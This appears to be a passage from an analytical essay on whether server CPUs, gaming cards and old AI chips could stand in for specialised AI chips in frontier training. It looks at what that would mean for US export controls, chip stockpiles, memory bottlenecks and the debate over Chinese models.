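Xeon servers with a fast link would thus begin to lose efficiency at about the size of Grok 4's run. With a link a quarter as fast, the limit falls 256-fold. All these numbers are very rough because they depend on high powers, and the figure for gaming cards ignores the slow connections between cards in the same server. Runs beyond the limit are still possible, but they waste more of the hardware as they get larger. The earlier estimate of $6.9 billion for a frontier run on Xeons therefore depends on an expensive network and efficient software.

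The limit may also be too low for every chip. Shortly before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published, another group found that useful batch sizes grow faster with training data than the pair had assumed. Using that result, Epoch AI raised the H100 limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit for commodity chips would presumably rise too.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives, sets a harder limit. A model with N parameters needs about 20N training tokens, so with batches of B tokens it takes 20N/B steps. In each step, the data must pass through all the layers and back. With two matrix products per layer in each direction, a delay of t after each product, and a total training time of T, the largest possible model has

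N = T × B / (80 × layers × t)

For a three-month training run with four million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the formula gives a limit of about 400 trillion parameters and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips doesn't raise this limit, because the steps have to happen one after another. The formula doesn't include arithmetic speed either, so slower chips with an equally fast network have the same limit.

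Over the internet, the limit is much lower. With a delay of 40 milliseconds after each matrix product, the same formula puts it at 82 billion parameters and 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than twice the compute of Covenant-72B. Internet runs avoid this limit by communicating less often. Agora sends data only between stages, and DiLoCo's participants wait for each other only once in many steps. Epoch AI's wall applies to training with the standard algorithm, which DiLoCo changes, so local steps could in principle let data centres train beyond it as well.

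## What cheaper hardware would mean for controls on AI chips

When a government stops a developer from buying AI chips, the developer has to pay what the same work costs on the next best hardware. By the earlier estimates, a frontier run on server CPUs with matrix units would cost two to ten times as much, and a developer paying ten times as much would fall about 1.4 years behind the frontier. Gaming cards do more arithmetic per dollar than data-centre GPUs, so where they are the substitute, a control on AI chips works only if buyers can't get enough cards or can't make them work together.

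### Why chips are a chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons governments can steer AI through chips. Large training runs are easy to detect because they take thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Sellers can withhold chips, which can't be copied the way code can. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when the paper came out in 2024.

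US export controls are based on the assumption that a buyer can't get the same result by combining many weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls do nothing to ensure this.

A switch to commodity chips would undermine some of the four reasons more than others. Officials could still count the chips, and a training run at a single site would be easier to detect, since Xeons and RTX 5090s need about four to six times as much power as B300s for the same work. Governments would mainly lose the ability to withhold chips. Millions of people and companies buy CPUs and gaming cards for ordinary purposes, and a government could hardly restrict all those sales without great damage to its own economy. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving non-AI computing and small-scale AI computing out of any controls.

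### The American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, limits sales of AI chips to China based on their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, so its TPP is about 5,000.

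The first version of the rules, issued in October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips with a speed of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This limit keeps makers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones that together perform just as well.

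At the end of 2025, the strictest category included data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A more lenient category covered some weaker chips. The Biden administration repeated these limits in a broader framework in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would drop the framework, but the limits predate it and stayed in force. The US government has changed the rules about once a year, so these details may change too.

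The relevant limit for gaming cards is 4,800. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* explains how it applies to the RTX 4090D, a slower version of Nvidia's former top card made for the Chinese market. Cards above the limit need a licence. However, they can qualify for an exception because their makers don't design or market them for data centres, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* BIS can refuse the exception.

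The table compares several chips using their makers' specifications. The second column uses each chip's best number format, and the third uses the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training.

| Chip | TPP | 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | about 56,000 | 2,250 | 8,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 989 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 210 | 1,792 |
| Xeon 6980P, at 2 GHz | 4,200 | 262 | 614 |
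| H20 | just under 2,400 | 148 | 4,000 |

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. In December 2025, the US government also approved sales of the much faster H200 to "approved customers", in return for 25% of the revenue. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calculates that this reduced the gap between the best unrestricted chip and the best exportable one from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. The gap is smaller for training, because the B300 gets its high TPP from a 4-bit format that developers use mainly for running models. In 16 bits, it is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200.

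TPP also doesn't measure memory performance. The H20 is the slowest chip in the table at arithmetic, behind even the Xeon, but it has more memory bandwidth than an H100, so it should generate text faster for a single user. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that export controls could also cover memory bandwidth, memory latency and the links inside a server. The rules would then better match what constrains AI chips in practice, and most commodity chips would fall well below any such thresholds.

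### If CPUs could replace AI chips

If SLIDE's results on CPUs held for AI in general, AI might advance faster, existing supercomputers could take over frontier training, Intel would matter more to regulators, and buyers could use the second-hand market to get around the controls. None of these effects looks large when quantified.

The sevenfold speedup used in the argument for faster progress compares two versions of SLIDE on the same CPUs, so it doesn't measure a lead over GPUs. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.2 to 2.5 years, a real sevenfold gain would equal six to seven years of progress. At the frontier, where compute has been growing fivefold a year, it would equal only about 1.2 years.

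Existing supercomputers looked more promising as a substitute for AI chips when the largest training runs were smaller. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, took a few times 10²³ FLOP to train, which Fugaku could do in under a week at 40% of its peak. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 19 years. Supercomputers like Fugaku are also few, well known and mostly government-owned, so they would be an unlikely way around the controls.

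Ordinary computers add little computing power. Kryś and colleagues calculate that GPUs provided about 94% of the computing power of the volunteer project Folding@home at its peak. About 280,000 GPUs supplied that share and 4.8 million CPUs supplied the other 6%, so one GPU provided roughly as much computing power as 270 CPUs. Most of those CPUs were older models without matrix units, but so are the CPUs in most computers that people already own.

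The rules already affect Intel's CPUs. BIS left CPUs off its list of the chip types it meant to control, but its performance limits apply to any chip. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found 13 Intel Xeons that seem to need an expedited licence for sale to China, and three CPUs from the start-up Tachyum that may need a full one. The Xeon 6980P is just under the performance limit of 4,800 at 2 GHz but exceeds it above 2.3 GHz. CSET calculates performance using the faster speed that a chip can sustain on all its cores, where the maker gives one.

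These CPUs come near the limits only because of their matrix units. With its matrix units switched off, the 6980P's TPP would fall from 4,200 to about 520. CSET expects Intel and AMD to sell versions with the units switched off in China if BIS doesn't change the rules. Buyers would need sixteen times as many of these Xeons for the same training run. A performance limit therefore starts to cover CPUs at about the point where they become useful for AI, even if its wording stays the same.

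The drawback is that the limit will cover more and more ordinary servers. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, and CSET warns that Chinese companies may move to domestic CPUs as a precaution, even if BIS restricts only the fastest models. Enforcement is also harder, because BIS tells chip factories to be suspicious of designs that combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors, and CPUs rarely have HBM. However, nearly all CPUs depend on instruction sets or core designs from a few suppliers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm, which gives regulators another way to intervene. RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use, makes this less effective.

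Used CPUs are cheap and plentiful, but their electricity costs make them a poor choice. The example run would take 8.8 million Xeons without matrix units. Even if those chips were free, the electricity to run them for 100 days would cost about $845 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same run on new B300s costs about $254 million, including electricity and wear on the chips. Used gaming cards are a more realistic option, since the older RTX 4090 does about as much arithmetic per joule as the RTX 5090.

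Old AI chips may matter more for controls than CPUs or consumer GPUs. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a data centre with limited power eventually has to replace its older chips, because newer ones earn several times as much per kilowatt. Once electricity and cooling cost more than a chip's output is worth, its resale value approaches zero. But an H100 still does nearly three times as much arithmetic per joule as the Xeon and about four times as much as the RTX 5090. A chip that a large AI company considers worn out may therefore be better than any new commodity chip, so rules that ignore old AI chips would leave a bigger gap than rules that ignore CPUs.

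### How far gaming cards could go

The IAPS report is the most detailed study of gaming cards as a substitute for AI chips. It is undated but probably from 2024, since IAPS uses it to ask Congress to approve a budget request for the 2025 fiscal year. IAPS simulated how many high-end gaming cards Chinese organisations could collect by 2035 under three scenarios. In the baseline, buyers hold back to avoid provoking tighter rules. The second assumes massive investment and continued access to the market, which IAPS considers implausible and uses as an upper bound. The third assumes better enforcement. To estimate how well the cards would train large models, IAPS reviewed the literature and interviewed experts on distributed computing.

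The simulations produced stockpiles of hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut the number by a factor of about three. IAPS thought that such a stockpile could be used to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. The stockpile would still fall short of the frontier, and would provide at most a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips.

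Some of the report's assumptions have aged. The table compares them with the RTX 5090, the B300 and the clusters of 2025.

| | IAPS | RTX 5090 and B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a data-centre GPU in gaming cards | more than 10 | about 27 |
| Advantage of gaming cards in theoretical speed per dollar | 3 to 6 times | 2.6 times |
| Advantage of data-centre GPUs in speed | 3 times in 2025, 5 times in 2035 | 10.7 times |
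| Data-centre GPUs in a leading training cluster | tens of thousands | more than 100,000 |

The figures aren't quite comparable, because IAPS estimated real training speed and the newer figure is a ratio of peak speeds. But IAPS expected the gap between the two kinds of GPU to widen over a decade, and it seems to have widened much faster. The H100, the standard when IAPS wrote, has a peak speed only 4.7 times that of the RTX 5090. IAPS pointed out that GPU makers have a reason to keep gaming cards worse at AI, so that companies buy the more expensive product. The RTX 5090's matrix units run at half speed in training, which is consistent with this.

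Even so, the conclusion about GPT-4 holds up well. At 20% of its peak, an RTX 5090 does 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 100 days. A hundred thousand of them could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, in 55 days. A million could match Grok 4's training run in about 140 days, if the network between them were good enough. But IAPS's larger stockpiles take years to build, and frontier runs would be 32 times larger after five years even if their compute doubled only once a year, far below the recent rate.

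Whether anyone would go to this trouble depends mainly on what other chips they can get. IAPS expected China to have little interest in gaming cards if it could make enough AI chips of its own. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will probably fall to 2.2% by 2027, which makes gaming cards more attractive. The approval of the H200 makes them less attractive, since one H200 has the peak speed of nearly five RTX 5090s and needs far less networking for the same work.

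*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that an international agreement on AI chips could probably exempt gaming cards, even though they may be more cost-effective. It argues that there are too few cards for a large secret stockpile, and that a state or big company using them at scale would attract attention. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would also be impractical. The paper concedes that malicious users would keep access to small amounts of computing power, so the exemption is reasonable only if the danger comes solely from very large training runs.

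The argument about attention assumes that the cards are in one place. Training across thousands of homes would leave no single large site to detect, and Kryś and colleagues worry that a network without a central operator would also have no off switch. They still expect companies with large data centres to stay ahead. The six most prominent start-ups in decentralised AI had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, less than a third of what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4.

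### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Large AI companies can use most efficiency gains too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys a number of operations at a rate set by the hardware, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(money))

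An improvement in either conversion has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers can train a better model for the same money.

Suppose a leading company can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, a smaller developer can afford 10²⁴, and some dangerous capability takes 10²⁵. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the smaller developer can afford 10²⁵ and gets the capability. The leader can now afford 10²⁷, so it still has 100 times as much computation as the smaller developer, but more developers have the dangerous capability.

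A method that worked only on CPUs would help the leader less at first, because its GPUs would get no faster. The leader would probably catch up quickly, since it can afford more CPUs than anyone else. Kryś and colleagues make a similar point about methods for training over slow links, which companies with several data centres can also adopt.

Pilz and colleagues also write that the leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, because extra compute eventually stops helping and others catch up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one. But leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, and both trends tend to widen the gap.

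Cheaper hardware undermines some aims of chip controls more than others. It does little harm to a government's efforts to keep its own companies ahead. But controls meant to keep a particular capability out of reach can only delay it, and cheaper commodity hardware shortens the delay. Pilz and colleagues say the leading companies can use this time to find a dangerous capability first and help others prepare defences. They add that defence may not work in every field, however much warning there is.

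People could still train or run some models under even the strictest controls on chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single RTX 5090 could do in two weeks at 40% of its peak speed. And once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody has to repeat the training, and a server with enough ordinary memory can run even a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 for a few users.

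### Factories and memory

Commodity chips come from many of the same factories as AI chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's gaming cards and AMD's server CPUs. Intel makes the Xeon 6980P itself, but with ASML's machines. A government that lost control over finished chips could therefore still control the machines that make them, as the US and the Netherlands already do with exports to China. Such controls take much longer to have an effect, because they limit how many chips a country can make in future but don't remove the ones it has. Sastry and colleagues mention the view that factories can make advanced chips without ASML's best machines, though much less efficiently.

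Memory is a bottleneck for every kind of chip. Kryś and colleagues note that fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced AI chips. CPUs avoid the expensive kind but need a great deal of the cheap kind. To use its full bandwidth, a Xeon 6980P needs modules in all twelve of its memory channels. With 32 GB modules, the example run requires these amounts:

| Machine | Memory per chip (GB) | Total (million GB) |
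|---|---|---|
| 552,000 Xeons | 384, DDR5 | 212 |
| 691,000 RTX 5090s | 32, GDDR7 | 22 |
| 64,000 B300s | 288, HBM3e | 18 |

At $3 per gigabyte, the Xeons' memory adds about $640 million to the $6.9 billion for the chips. If memory prices rise fivefold, the Xeons' memory adds $3.2 billion, almost as much as the B300s cost with their memory included.

The memory shortage of 2026 shows that demand for AI chips can cause such price rises. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's HBM and most of its ordinary memory. As AI companies bought more HBM, the makers shifted production towards it, and ordinary memory became scarce and expensive as well. Someone who turns to CPUs because AI chips are scarce may therefore find that memory for the CPUs is scarce too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports export controls, says that Nvidia's older Hopper chips,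 such as the H200, similarly compete with its newer ones for much of the same HBM, factory capacity and packaging.

A shared bottleneck is only useful to regulators if they can restrict it selectively. US controls have covered HBM since December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes this as an extension of the country-wide rules on chips. HBM2, a standard from about eight years ago, is generally still allowed, but newer versions are not. The rule makes it harder for China to build its own AI chips but doesn't affect Xeons or gaming cards, which use other memory. Restricting DDR5 would affect them, along with nearly every new server and laptop. Controls further up the supply chain would therefore cover more products and cost more.

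### Chinese models and the dispute over export controls

Chinese developers have trained strong models despite the controls. The best-known, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, were trained on specialised chips, and Tencent says it trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, which are Nvidia GPUs. Critics often cite such models as evidence that the controls fail, but the models have little bearing on whether AI needs specialised hardware.

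DeepSeek-V3 ran on H800s, so it isn't clear evidence about the controls. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at CSIS, told Congress that Nvidia could legally sell A800s and H800s to China until October 2023, and that some officials had recognised the problem by December 2022. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023. The H800 matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and differs mainly in its slower links, so DeepSeek demonstrated how well good software can cope with slow communication between very fast chips.

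Critics of export controls have a better argument than the example of DeepSeek. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that controls encourage rivals to develop their own chips and software. It calls this "an inevitable outcome", after which the controls would no longer be useful in foreign policy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (January 2026) draws a similar conclusion from history. Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, but the United States and continental Europe built up competing industries anyway. The paper finds little evidence that a gap created by export controls would last, and recommends investing in innovation instead.

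Defenders reply that the controls work when governments apply them in time. IFP's *The H20 Problem* blames several setbacks on delays. For example, news of the planned HBM controls leaked almost six months before they took effect, and Huawei stockpiled a year's supply. IFP also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said money had never been the company's problem and pointed to the bans on chips.

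The defenders have the stronger evidence for the next few years. If Huawei's capacity falls from 5.3% to 2.2% of Nvidia's, a complete Chinese replacement is some way off, even if the decline mostly reflects Nvidia's growth. The British example covers decades, whereas at the current growth rate a delay of two years means a 25-fold difference in compute. Over a longer period, the critics may well be right, because each extension of the controls, including one to CPUs, gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips.

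China's alternatives to imported AI chips already include a CPU, the LX2, which is used in the LineShine supercomputer. American limits on selling finished chips don't restrict the LX2 because China doesn't have to import it. But like specialised AI chips, the LX2 needs high-bandwidth memory, and producing it in large numbers takes advanced factories. If chips like the LX2 ever became a serious way to build frontier models, the controls that could slow them would be those on memory and chipmaking machines.
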